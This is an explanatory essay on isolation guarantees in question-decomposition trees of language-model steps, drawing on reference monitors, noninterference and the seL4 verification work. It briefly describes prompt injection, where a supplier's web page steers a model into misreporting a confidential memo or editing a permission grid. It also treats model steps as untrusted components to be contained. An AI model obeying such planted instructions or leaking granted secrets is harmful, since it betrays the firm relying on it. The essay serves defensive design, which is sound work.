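# The trusted computing base of a question-decomposition tree

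## What is a question-decomposition tree, and what does it mean to trust a part of it?

A question-decomposition tree is a method for answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. A language model or a person takes the first question and writes some sub-questions. Others answer those, splitting them further where they need to, and pass their answers back up the tree until the first question can be answered. Each participant sees only its own question, perhaps a document or two, and the answers to the sub-questions it wrote.

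Designers of such systems often claim that the participants work in isolation, so that a mistake, a secret or a malicious instruction in one branch stays out of the others. The claim depends on ordinary software, which has to carry text from one participant to the next and hold everything else back. Security engineers call the parts that such a claim depends on the trusted computing base, or TCB.

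### Factored cognition

The research non-profit Ought studied trees of this kind under the name factored cognition. Its introduction to the project, *Factored Cognition*, opens with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you get its answer immediately. You could answer many more questions this way than you could alone. If every copy could also use 100 copies, and so on, it is unclear which problems, if any, you could not solve.

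Ought wanted small pieces so that it could train a machine-learning system to deliberate. Training required recordings of deliberation, and the only concrete way its researchers knew to get them was to have people think in explicit actions within narrow contexts. If each person works briefly on one question and then leaves, nobody builds up an understanding of the problem that is missing from the record. Ought's 2022 tutorial for programmers, *Factored Cognition*, contrasts "process-based" systems, where people supervise the separate reasoning steps, with "outcome-based" ones, where they supervise only the final result.

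The first tools were two open-source prototypes that Ought announced in its July *Progress update* (2018). Mosaic, a web app by Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, let people create and edit trees of questions and answers but automated nothing. Patchwork did a similar job from the command line, and Ought built it with multiple users and later automation in mind. By December, groups of people were trying out decomposition in Mosaic, according to that month's *Progress update* (2018). Ought called these experiments exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence.

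Questions and answers in these trees could contain pointers, which are references that stand in for longer texts. Without them, anyone asking about a novel would have to paste the novel into the question. Pointers also complicate the isolation claim. In Ought's design, a workspace received nothing from the other workspaces except its question and the answers to its own sub-questions. But even a one-line question may contain a pointer to an archive, so how isolated a workspace is depends on what the software reveals when somebody opens the pointer.

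Newer systems replace the people with a language model that calls itself, and in some of them the model also decides where each question goes. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, describe a model with two tools. "Call" opens a fresh context that holds only the sub-question, and "return" closes that context, discards the working and passes the answer to the waiting parent context. They prove that with contexts of length proportional to S, where S is at least the length of the input, such a model can solve any problem whose running time is exponential in S. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, found that models trained this way also stayed accurate on much longer problems than those in training, while models that read the whole history in one sequence had learned shortcuts from text outside the subproblem.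 Both papers include the isolation of each context in the mathematical definition, but one variant of the definition places the original prompt at the start of every child context, so every child reads the root question. A working system needs program code that implements the definition.

### One tree, from question to answer

Suppose a firm wants to know whether to buy one of its suppliers. It puts the question to a root step, R. A step is one model call, or one person's session, that receives a context and returns text, either an answer or further sub-questions. R's context holds the firm's question and the names of three documents, but not their contents. R returns three sub-questions together. S1 is to look at the supplier's public accounts, S2 at a confidential memo setting out the board's limits for the purchase, and S3 at the supplier's own web page.

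The harness, which is all the ordinary code that runs the tree, then takes over. Its router determines which step handles a question, in what order and with which documents. The context assembler builds the exact text that the step receives. A memory store keeps the documents, answers and any intermediate results between steps.

S1 finds its question too broad and asks two sub-questions, S1a about the supplier's debts and S1b about its sales, passing each a pointer to the accounts. Both answer directly. The assembler then builds S1 a new context with the two sub-answers added, and S1 writes its own answer for R. S2 and S3 answer without asking sub-questions. When R has all three sub-answers in its context, it writes a recommendation.

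| Step | Subject of its question | Document it may read | Where its answer goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Whether to buy | None | The firm |
| S1 | The supplier's finances | Public accounts | R |
| S1a | Debts | Public accounts | S1 |
| S1b | Sales | Public accounts | S1 |
| S2 | The board's limits | Confidential memo | R |
| S3 | The supplier's claims about itself | Supplier's web page | R |

Ought's formal description had the same two parts. A policy maps a context to an action, such as asking a sub-question, and a transition function takes the context and the action and produces the next contexts. People or models supply the policy, and programmers write the transition function. The isolation claim is mostly about the transition function.

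Only S2 may read the memo, because an S3 that knew the firm's top price could reveal it to the supplier. S3 works on text the supplier wrote, and if it fetches pages itself, every request it sends reaches the supplier's server. Only S3 may read the web page, because the supplier's text could steer S2. A web page can include a sentence addressed to any model that reads it, which security researchers call prompt injection, and if S2 mistook that sentence for an instruction, it might misreport the board's limits.

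R gets only one round of questions in this tree. This matters because if R could read S2's answer and then ask S3 a new question, the wording of that question might carry information from the memo to S3, even if every part of the harness worked as its programmers intended. The firm does, however, want both documents to influence R's final recommendation. An isolation guarantee is therefore the claim that only named sources can influence a given step, and only through named paths.

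### What "trusted" means

In computer security, trusting something means depending on it, not thinking well of it. *Security in Distributed Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Lampson (2005), defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as "everything that security depends on" and lists configuration among its elements, along with hardware and software. The US Department of Defense had made the term official in 1985, in its criteria for grading the security of computer systems. Those criteria define the TCB as all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy, and they require the designer to ensure that protection does not rely on anything outside that set. The boundary is harder to draw when a system runs on many machines, as in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992). A tree that sends its questions to a remote model service is such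 a system.

The TCB of a tree consists of the parts whose failure could break a stated guarantee. The guarantee holds no matter how the other parts behave.

Calling the context assembler trusted is thus more a warning than a compliment. If a bug makes it paste the wrong document, the memo ends up in S3's context, and nothing S3 does can remove it. S2 may be the best model on the market and still count as untrusted for this purpose, because even if it copied the entire memo into its answer, the answer would go only to R.

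The qualification "for this purpose" is necessary because which parts of the tree are trusted depends on the guarantee. Lampson's slides likewise pair each TCB with a policy. If the policy is that a network may make only outgoing web connections, the TCB starts with the firewall that lets those connections through. In the tree, if the guarantee is that the memo does not reach S3, S1a is outside the TCB because nothing it writes could bring the memo to S3. If the guarantee is that R receives the correct figure for the supplier's debts, the TCB includes both S1a and S1, which passes the figure on.

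Enforcement also depends on people. According to the 1985 criteria, a TCB can enforce a policy only if administrators enter the right settings, such as each user's clearance. Here, somebody at the firm has to attach the memo to S2. If they attach it to S3 by mistake, the harness will enforce the wrong rule even though it is working correctly.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), which studies AI agents that use tools, defines the TCB by influence rather than dependence, as a component or assumption that an attacker cannot influence. It also says that the language model has become a central part of the TCB in many such agents. These two statements are hard to reconcile, since a supplier can influence a model that reads the supplier's web page. The older definition avoids this difficulty because it includes whatever a guarantee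 depends on, suitable or not. If an attacker can influence something in the TCB, it still belongs there, and the designer has found a problem.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force studied a problem much like the firm's. People with different security clearances had to share one computer, any of them might be hostile, and all of them could run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the panel's proposal, a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" in the squares. In the firm's grid, the memo's column has "read" in S2's row and nothing in S3's.

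Anderson required three things of any such mechanism.

- **It must be tamper-proof.** Suppose the harness keeps its grid in the same store where steps leave their notes. S3 reads an instruction that the supplier planted and writes a "note" over one line of the grid. The monitor goes on checking every request, but now against a list that the supplier has edited.

- **It must always be invoked.** Suppose the harness checks permissions when it opens a document but skips the check when it restores an interrupted run from a backup. After a crash, S3 could receive whatever the backup contains.

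- **It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.** A programmer can read a single page of permission-checking code in an afternoon, and with six steps and three documents there are only 18 combinations to try. Spread the same check across a large framework with plug-ins, retries and caches, and nobody can say that they have looked at every route.

Anderson's comment on the second requirement also gives a way to find the TCB. He reasoned that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs belong to the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. So the code that restores backups is in the firm's TCB, whether or not its author had security in mind.

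Anderson saw the third requirement as the only basis for certifying a system. The Air Force could hire teams to attack its computers, and such teams had so far always got in. But if a team had failed, Anderson wrote, the system's security would still have been unknown. Analysts need something small enough to reason about in full, and the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel later pursued that standard with machine-checked proofs.

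He applied the requirements to a computer in actual use, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, then the monitor had roughly 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and penetration teams had already broken into it. A harness that can open every document in the store while working on one step is in a similar position. If it is treated as the monitor, all of it has to meet the three requirements.

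Anderson's concept of a reference monitor takes for granted that the system knows who each user is, that the hardware works, and that somebody has protected the building and the communication lines. In a tree, the corresponding assumptions concern the servers that run the model and the people who answer questions, one of whom might answer at S2 in the morning and at S3 in the afternoon.

### Noninterference

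A monitor controls who opens which documents, but a step can still learn about a document it never opened, for instance from the wording of a question written by someone who did. Covering such routes requires a statement about influence, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied under the name noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains it in terms of security domains, the separate compartments of a system. One domain is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

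The firm could at least imagine testing this by running the tree twice with different memos and keeping everything else the same. If S3's contexts match letter for letter in both runs, and would match for any two memos, then the memo does not interfere with S3. To test for the second harm, the firm would instead use two versions of the web page and compare S2's contexts. Goguen and Meseguer wrote for deterministic machines, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so both runs must use the same random draws.

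This demand is much stricter than requiring that S3's context contain no sentences from the memo, because a paraphrase or a hint would also violate it. Suppose the assembler stamps each context with the time of day and the router runs S2 before S3. A longer memo makes S2 take longer, which changes the stamp on S3's context, so the memo has interfered with S3 although no step did anything wrong. Yang and colleagues want a related property for reasons other than secrecy. They argue that when an answer depends only on the subproblem, changing the surrounding text should not change the model's prediction, and that a recursive model satisfies this by construction.

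### Guarantees with and without conditions on the steps

The guarantee that the memo does not interfere with S3 holds even if every step misbehaves, for example if S2 copies out the memo in full, R writes nonsense, and S1b returns abuse. S3's context is still the same whichever memo the board wrote, because R wrote the question for S3 before anything derived from the memo reached R, and because the harness delivers S2's answer only to R and adds no time stamp to S3's context that could reveal anything about the memo. Such a guarantee is unconditional in the sense that it holds for every possible output of every step, provided the TCB works. That is a large assumption, but it concerns code that programmers can inspect.

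Now suppose the firm wants to show R's recommendation to an outside adviser without revealing the board's top price. It instructs S2 to report only whether the purchase falls within the board's limits. If S2 complies, R never learns the price and cannot repeat it. If S2 does not comply, the price reaches R along a path the design allows, and the harness does not stop it because it checks only where answers go, not what they contain. This guarantee is behaviour-dependent, meaning that it holds only if a step answers accurately, honestly or with a bounded rate of error. It therefore adds S2 to the TCB.

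Better training makes S2 more likely to comply, but the guarantee is still probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model trained never to do something will refrain only with some probability, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. Their example is a monitor that correctly refuses access 99 times in 100. That may be good enough against accidents, but an attacker can search for the case where it fails. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that nobody will manage to build provable defences on such a base.

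The firm still needs behaviour-dependent guarantees, because it wants a recommendation that is sound as well as discreet. No harness, however carefully checked, can stop S1a from misreading the accounts.

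## What did the seL4 proofs establish, and what do they assume?

Anderson wanted a protection mechanism small enough for people to analyse completely. seL4 is an operating-system kernel small enough for this, and its developers have proved mathematically that it can keep hostile programs apart. The proofs concern programs that share one processor and involve no language model, but they are a useful precedent for a question-decomposition tree because they come with an exact theorem, a list of its assumptions, and a list of features that users must switch off.

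### Microkernels and capabilities

The kernel of an operating system is the part that runs with full control of the hardware. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview of the kernel for reliability engineers. A microkernel leaves out everything that an ordinary program could do instead. seL4 is a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines, and its device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. If an attacker takes over a driver, the kernel still keeps the driver out of other programs' memory.

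A program on seL4 can read a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to one object with a set of rights, such as reading or writing. The kernel stores the capabilities, and programs refer to them by address. A program can make up an address, but the kernel rejects it if there is no capability at that address. In the firm's tree, S2 would hold a capability to read the memo and S3 would hold none.

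For stronger separation, a designer divides the system into partitions, each containing some programs, their memory and the kernel objects they use. A partition is the closest thing in seL4 to a step in a tree.

### Functional correctness

The first proof concerns whether the kernel's C code does what its designers specified. They wrote an abstract specification, which describes the effect of every kernel operation without saying how the code achieves it. Klein and colleagues then proved that the code refines the specification, which means that the code can do only things the specification permits. In symbols, if C is the code, A the specification, *s* any starting state and *e* any sequence of events, then

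execution(C, *s*, *e*) ⊆ execution(A, *s*, *e*)

where "execution" stands for the set of states that can result. Suppose a specification allows a program that requests a number to receive any unused one. Code that always hands out the lowest unused number refines it, because the lowest unused number is one of the permitted results. Code that sometimes hands out a number already in use does not.

The team completed this proof on 29 July 2009, a date that the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* marks every year. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues put the effort at around 25 person-years in *seL4*, their 2013 paper on information flow. Heiser puts it at 11 person-years, excluding reusable tools and frameworks. He counts 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of C.

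Processors do not run C directly, so the 2013 paper had to assume that the compiler translated the code correctly. Researchers have since removed that assumption for some processors with a tool that proves the compiled program behaves like the C code. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel, lists this result for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

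A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification lets one program read another's secrets. The security proofs therefore had to establish properties of the specification as well.

### Integrity and authority confinement

In 2011 Sewell and colleagues proved two properties of seL4 in about 10 person-months. Both refer to an access-control policy, a diagram with an arrow for each kind of authority that one group of programs has over another. For example, a policy might allow group B to read from group A, and A to send notifications to B.

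Integrity means that a running program can change something only if its capabilities authorise the change. B may only read from A, so nothing in A changes while B is running, whatever calls B makes to the kernel. Authority confinement means that no program can gain authority beyond what the policy allows. Without it, B could acquire a capability to write to A and then use it without violating integrity. Together, the two properties protect A from B through any sequence of operations. Authority confinement holds only if the policy forbids separate groups from passing capabilities to one another.

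Neither property covers everything a program might learn. The integrity proof limits which memory a program can read, but RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V processor design, points out that blocking reads is not enough to stop secrets leaking. The kernel reads its own records whenever it handles a request, and the result it returns may depend on another program's data.

### The information-flow proof

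Murray and colleagues dealt with such leaks in 2013 by proving a form of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C that then made up the kernel. They first turned the access-control policy into an information-flow policy, which states which partitions may send information to which others. They treated the kernel's scheduler, which selects the partition to run next, as a partition of its own. The scheduler may influence every other partition, since each can detect that it is running, but no other partition may influence the scheduler. Otherwise any partition could signal to any other by affecting which one ran next.

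The property is intransitive, so permission to send information from A to B and from B to C does not imply permission to send it directly from A to C. The firm's tree needs this distinction because S1a may send its figures to S1, and S1 may send its answer to R, but S1a should not write to R directly.

The theorem compares two possible states of the machine, much as the firm might compare two runs with different memos. For any partition *p* and any number of steps *n*, the permitted sources are the partitions that the policy allows to send information to *p* during those *n* steps, directly or through others. If the two states agree on the scheduler's data and on the contents of every permitted source, then *p* will have the same contents after *n* steps from either state, even if everything else in the machine differs between them.

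Murray and colleagues proved a condition on single steps that is equivalent to the full theorem, so they did not have to reason about long runs directly. They split this condition into cases.

- If the running partition may not send information to *p*, the integrity theorem already shows that the step leaves *p* unchanged.

- If it may, they had to show that *p*'s new contents depend only on *p*, the scheduler and the running partition. This took most of the work.

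- If *p* is the scheduler, they had to show that no other partition's activity affects it.

Some of the hardest proofs in the second case concerned sending a notification. The kernel has to read the state of the receiver's side to deliver the notification, so Murray and colleagues had to check every state that side could be in and show that none of them made a difference visible to the sender. They also had to prove that when the kernel switches partitions, it leaves nothing from the previous one in a page of memory that all programs share.

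This version of noninterference hides a partition's contents but not its existence. Any partition may have access to the schedule, which reveals that other partitions exist and how often they run. A tree designer who wants to keep the existence of a confidential memo hidden from S3 would need a stronger theorem.

### Why the proof could use the simpler specification

Murray and colleagues did nearly all this reasoning on the abstract specification, then used refinement to carry the result over to the C code. The specification was 4,970 lines long in the proof tool's language, and it is much easier to reason about than C. They estimated that this approach cut the work by about a factor of ten.

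Ordinary refinement, however, does not guarantee secrecy. In the earlier example, the specification allows a program that requests a number to receive any unused one. Code that chooses the number based on a secret in another partition still refines this specification, because it returns only unused numbers, but its choice reveals something about the secret to the requesting program. An implementation can leak confidential data in this way wherever the specification leaves open a choice that a program can observe.

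Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had prepared for this the year before in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, with a definition that rules out all such visible choices. If a secure specification meets this definition, any code that refines it is also secure. The seL4 specification did not meet it at first, because in several places the kernel made a visible choice using data that the specification did not mention. The proof attempt exposed each of these choices as a possible leak. The team rewrote those parts of the specification in more detail and then repaired the earlier proofs to match.

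That rewriting took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The security proofs took 26, and a new scheduler the remaining 2. Anyone who writes a specification for a harness will meet the same problem. For example, a specification that lets the router run sub-questions in any order also permits a router that chooses the order according to what is in the memo.

### Every program is an attacker

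Murray and colleagues assume that once the system has started, every program outside the kernel is malicious and colluding with the others. The attackers have the source code and the configuration of the whole system, and lack only the contents of the other partitions. They may run any instructions and attempt any call to the kernel, and the theorem does not include a probability that a program will behave well.

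This is the precedent for treating every step of a tree as arbitrary, as the firm's unconditional guarantee about the memo does. Such a guarantee still holds if the model changes, because it already covered every answer the new model could give.

The same assumption limits what the theorem guarantees. If A is allowed to send to B, the theorem still holds even when a malicious A sends B every secret it has.

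The seL4 setting is also simpler than a tree in one respect. Murray and colleagues assume a physically secured machine with a single processor, where a program's behaviour depends only on the registers and memory it can read. A step in a tree that runs on a distant server or can search the web has other inputs.

### What the proofs take on trust

The proof tool, Isabelle/HOL, checks every deduction with a small core of code, so a mistake in the logic is unlikely. *What the Proofs Assume*, a page by the seL4 Foundation, which oversees the kernel, advises anyone worried about the proofs to worry about the assumptions.

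Two of these assumptions concern code. The proofs don't cover about 340 lines of ARM assembly (450 in the 2013 paper), which handle kernel entry, kernel exit and direct hardware access, or about 1,200 lines of boot code, which load the kernel and bring it to its first consistent state. People have reviewed this code by hand, but the proofs assume it is correct.

The proofs also assume that the processor works as the formal model describes, that nobody tampers with it, and that the kernel's handling of caches, the small fast memories inside a processor, does not affect what programs compute. The Foundation acknowledges that the proofs are weaker in their treatment of memory while the kernel is running, because the developers identified the necessary conditions themselves and the proof tool could not check that their list was complete.

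Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). DMA bypasses the mechanism that keeps programs apart, so a misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that such devices are either absent or do not misbehave, and the second assumption requires someone to verify their drivers. Many processors include a unit that restricts which memory devices can access, but no verified configuration covers it.

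The largest omission is timing. The formal model represents time only as a count of clock ticks, so it covers information that programs store but not information that they convey by running faster or slower. Murray and colleagues describe two timing channels that certainly existed. If two partitions share a cache, one can tell from the speed of its own memory accesses what the other has been using. A partition can also overrun its turn by calling the kernel just before the turn ends, and the next partition can measure the resulting delay. Emptying the caches at every switch or refusing kernel calls near the end of a turn would help, but such remedies reduce performance. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can remove these channels completely on modern commodity hardware, and that the realistic aim is to reduce how much information they carry. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*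 (Sison, 2026) reports continuing work to prove that no information leaks through the timing of caches and similar hardware. That work relies entirely on new guarantees from the hardware.

Some of these assumptions have turned out to be false. In more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, but small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) describes two that also affected verified configurations. In one, a program with enough authority over its own memory could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory no longer in use. In the other, the kernel failed to save and restore one processor register properly when it switched between programs, so one program could overwrite another's value. The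 proofs had assumed that the cache operations and the switching code were correct.

For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues.

Heiser writes that verification takes the kernel out of the trusted computing base, since users need only trust mathematics, the assumptions and the hardware. The kernel is still part of the base under the 1985 definition, because isolation would fail if the kernel did. The proof replaces careful reading as the reason to rely on roughly 10,000 lines of the kernel, but careful reading is still the reason to rely on some 1,500 lines of assembly and boot code.

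### What the configuration has to rule out

seL4 is a general-purpose kernel, and some of its ordinary features leak information between partitions. Murray and colleagues rewrote one of these, the scheduler, and excluded others by restricting how people may set the system up.

The original scheduler, which had to be replaced, ran whichever program had the highest priority. A partition could therefore detect whether another had work to do from the timing of its own turns. The new scheduler gives each partition a fixed length of time in a fixed order. If a partition has nothing to do, the processor sits idle until the turn is over. A router that reads the sub-answers so far before deciding which step to run next is closer to the original scheduler.

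Partitions may not receive interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention, because the kernel does not keep one partition's interrupts separate from another's. Drivers must instead check their devices at intervals.

Partitions that need a one-way channel may not exchange synchronous messages, because the sender waits until the receiver is ready, and this reveals something about the receiver. The information-flow policy counts any such connection as two-way. Information can flow one way through shared memory that one side can only read, or through notifications for which the sender never waits. In a tree, a parent asks a question and waits for an answer, so information must flow both ways between R and S2. An isolation claim for the tree has to allow for this and focus on steps that never exchange messages with each other, such as S2 and S3.

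Deleting objects caused a problem that nobody on the project had explicitly considered before the proof began. The kernel destroys an object when somebody deletes the last capability to it, so the effect of a deletion reveals whether anyone else still holds one. Murray and colleagues solved this by requiring a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, kept where no partition can reach it. No partition can then delete the last copy, so deletions no longer leak this information. A memory store that deletes a document when the last pointer to it is removed could leak in the same way.

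The first program to run makes all these settings. The kernel gives it complete authority over the machine, and it creates the partitions, gives each its capabilities, sets up the permitted channels and then destroys itself. The theorem applies only from that point on. If the program gives a capability to the wrong partition, the kernel will enforce the wrong policy without a fault, just as the firm's harness would if somebody attached the memo to S3. Since version 15.0.0, start-up code outside the kernel also sets the order in which partitions run, according to the upgrade notes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release*, so that order must be set correctly too. In some configurations, a verified initialiser reduces the risk by setting up the system to match a written description of which capabilities each partition should hold, but somebody still has to write that description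 correctly.

### Which versions have which proofs in 2026

Each proof applies to one configuration of the kernel on one kind of processor. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* gives the details, and two announcements from 2026 update it. The Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Proofcraft also proved functional correctness on RISC-V for the "mixed-criticality" version, which can guarantee processor time to urgent tasks.

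| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7), Sabre Lite board | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Proved | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Proved | Proved | Proved | None listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Proved | None listed | None listed | None listed |
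| 64-bit x86 | Proved, except for an optimised "fast path" | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The x86 row matters most to anyone who runs a harness on an ordinary server, since most servers use x86 processors and the security proofs do not cover them. Coverage also varies between boards with the same architecture. The IMX8MM-EVK board uses the same 32-bit Arm architecture as the Sabre Lite, but the kernel's configuration for it has only a proof of functional correctness. Heiser notes that all the verification so far applies to a single processor core, although work on a multicore version is under way.

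Even with the right configuration, the proofs cover only the kernel, not the programs that run on it. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk to seL4 users, Andronick warns against inferring "my system enforces isolation" from "my system is built on a verified seL4 configuration". Suppose the firm ran its entire harness inside one partition. The kernel would protect the harness from other programs on the machine, but it would not stop the context assembler from pasting the memo into S3's context, because that would happen inside the partition. Sison describes a narrower gap, between what the kernel's manual would lead programmers to expect of its calls and what the proofs have so far established about them.

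### Attacks on working systems

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran trials in its HACMS programme in which attackers began with control of one partition. This is a harder test of isolation than an attack from outside, because the attackers are already inside the system and only have to escape the partition. It is also close to the threat model of the proofs, which assumes that attackers control every partition.

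The test matches how engineers use the kernel. Slides by Heiser (2017) show a design that puts a complete Linux system, with the camera and the wireless connection, in a compartment marked "untrusted, contained", separate from the radio driver and the encryption. Nobody has verified Linux, but this design doesn't require that as long as the compartment keeps Linux contained.

In 2021, DARPA challenged visitors at the DEF CON hacking conference to steal a drone. Heiser reports that nobody managed to compromise its seL4-based system.

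These trials test things that the proofs leave out, such as the boot code, the hardware and the machine's configuration. Each trial covers only one machine and the methods its attackers tried, and Anderson's objection to penetration teams fully applies. The trials also provide little evidence about secrecy, because taking control of a drone is plainly visible, but an attacker can read a few bits of a secret from cache timing without disturbing anything.

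## What would an isolation theorem for a tree say, and what does its proof use?

A theorem about the firm's tree can take the same form as seL4's, comparing two runs and showing that everything visible to a particular step is the same in both. A tree is much simpler than a kernel, so the proof takes about a page. Almost every line relies on the harness doing some particular thing correctly.

### The theorem

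R works twice in the firm's tree, once to write the sub-questions and once to write the recommendation. These count as two steps, R-ask and R-answer. S1 likewise divides into S1-ask and S1-answer.

For any step v, write

output(v) = fᵥ(context(v), rᵥ)

where rᵥ stands for the random draws that the model uses to pick its words. The draws are fresh, meaning that they are independent of the documents and of every other step's draws. The function fᵥ can be any function at all, including one that an attacker controls.

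Before the run, the firm fixes which documents each step may read, which earlier outputs the assembler may place in each step's context, and the order of the steps. If a step may decide how many sub-questions to ask, the firm lists the maximum number in advance, and the unused ones get empty contexts. Say that step u can reach step v if u's output may enter v's context, directly or through other steps. The theorem is as follows.

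> If two runs differ only in the contents of one document, and the firm granted that document neither to v nor to any step that can reach v, then v's context has the same probability distribution in both runs.

The theorem refers to distributions because a model's random draws can make two runs differ even when the documents don't change. It guarantees that any particular context is exactly as likely with one version of the document as with another. Someone who reads v's context therefore learns nothing about the document, however much computing power they have.

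In the firm's tree, only R-ask can reach S3, and R-ask reads no documents. The memo therefore has no effect on S3's context. The same reasoning applies to the supplier's web page and S2, so one theorem covers both the leak of the board's limits and the planted instruction. But if R-ask could choose which document to attach to which question, the firm would have to list the memo among the documents S3 might read, and the theorem would no longer protect it.

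### The proof

The proof shows that if both runs use the same random draws at every step, v's context is identical in the two runs, letter for letter. The proof is by induction on the steps in the order they run, so at v we can assume the result for every earlier step that meets the theorem's condition.

The assembler builds v's context from v's documents and the outputs of certain earlier steps. The proof assumes here that the assembler includes only permitted items.

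The documents are the same in both runs because the one that differs is not among them. This inference also assumes that the memory store returns the content written under each name. If the store mixed up two names, it could return the memo when the assembler requested the web page.

Now take any earlier step u whose output enters v's context. Every step that can reach u can also reach v, so u meets the theorem's condition and its context is the same in both runs. Its draws are also the same, so its output, fᵤ(context(u), rᵤ), is the same, provided that an answer depends only on the context and the draws. A person who remembered an earlier session would break this assumption. The store must also pass u's output to the assembler unaltered.

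All the permitted ingredients of v's context now match, so the context matches unless the assembler adds something else, such as a time stamp that reveals how long earlier steps took. The proof therefore assumes that no step observes timing.

The argument starts with the first step to run, which receives no outputs from other steps. The contexts match for every possible set of draws, and each set has the same probability in both runs, so the distributions match.

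The proof uses no property of fᵥ, so the guarantee is unconditional, just as seL4's theorem holds even if every program outside the kernel is malicious. The proof also covers steps that collude. One set of draws fixes all the contexts at once, so S3 and S1a could compare everything they had seen and still learn nothing about the memo.

Two of the assumptions are easy to break by accident. Suppose a programmer makes runs repeatable by having every step draw from one seeded stream of pseudo-random numbers. If S2 writes a longer answer, it uses more of the stream, and S3 gets different numbers. S3's output now depends on the memo, even though its context is the same. Giving each step its own stream avoids this.

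Timing can also leak information even when no step has a clock. If S2 runs first and S3 then fetches the supplier's page, a longer memo makes S3's request arrive later. The theorem's conclusion about S3's context is still true, but the supplier's server records the arrival time. Running S3 before S2 closes this channel.

### The order of the questions

Influence runs down a tree through questions and up through sub-answers. When R writes all three sub-questions at once, the paths are as follows.

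| Step | Steps whose outputs enter its context | Documents that can influence its context |
|---|---|---|
| R-ask | None | None |
| S1-ask | R-ask | Public accounts |
| S1a and S1b | S1-ask | Public accounts |
| S1-answer | R-ask, S1-ask, S1a, S1b | Public accounts |
| S2 | R-ask | Confidential memo |
| S3 | R-ask | Supplier's web page |
| R-answer | R-ask, S1-answer, S2, S3 | All three |

Suppose that R reads S2's answer before it writes S3's question. Information from the memo can then reach S3 even if nobody is malicious. If S2 reports that the board will pay up to 40 million, R might sensibly ask S3 whether the supplier's page mentions offers above 40 million. S3's context then contains the board's top price. Even if R could only choose whether to ask S3 a standard question, that choice could reveal whether the purchase was within the board's limits.

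Steps that answer questions from the same round cannot influence one another. If the parent asks in several rounds, earlier rounds can influence later ones but not the reverse. The firm could therefore ask S3 before S2, which would keep the memo from reaching S3 but could let the supplier's text steer the question that S2 receives. Asking both at once prevents both harms, but R then cannot use what it learns from one document to ask a better question about the other. That may be a serious loss for a hard question, and a designer who won't accept it can instead limit how much information an early answer carries.

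### How much an answer can carry

Suppose S2's answer must be one of n fixed values, and somebody who sees it tries to guess the board's top price. Let p be the chance that their best guess would be right without the answer. With the answer, they can prepare one guess for each value, n in all. Each guess has probability at most p of being the true price, so their chance of success is at most n × p, a gain of at most log₂ n bits.

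If S2 may answer only "within the limits", "outside the limits" or "unclear", the bound is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the top price was equally likely to be any of 1,000 figures, seeing the answer raises the chance of guessing it from 1 in 1,000 to at most 3 in 1,000. If S2 may instead write any 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,320 bits, which is enough for the top price and several sentences of the memo.

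The bound also applies to R's question to S3. That question may be long, but it depends on the memo only through S2's answer, so it carries at most 1.58 bits about the memo whatever R does. This guarantee, too, depends only on the harness rejecting every answer outside the list.

A designer has to count every outcome that R can see. If a rejected answer produces a visible error, there are four possible outcomes rather than three, and the bound is 2 bits. The bound also grows with repeated questions, since ten three-valued answers have 59,049 possible combinations, more than enough to identify one price among 1,000. The number of bits doesn't measure how valuable the information is, since a single bit can reveal whether the board would pay more than 40 million.

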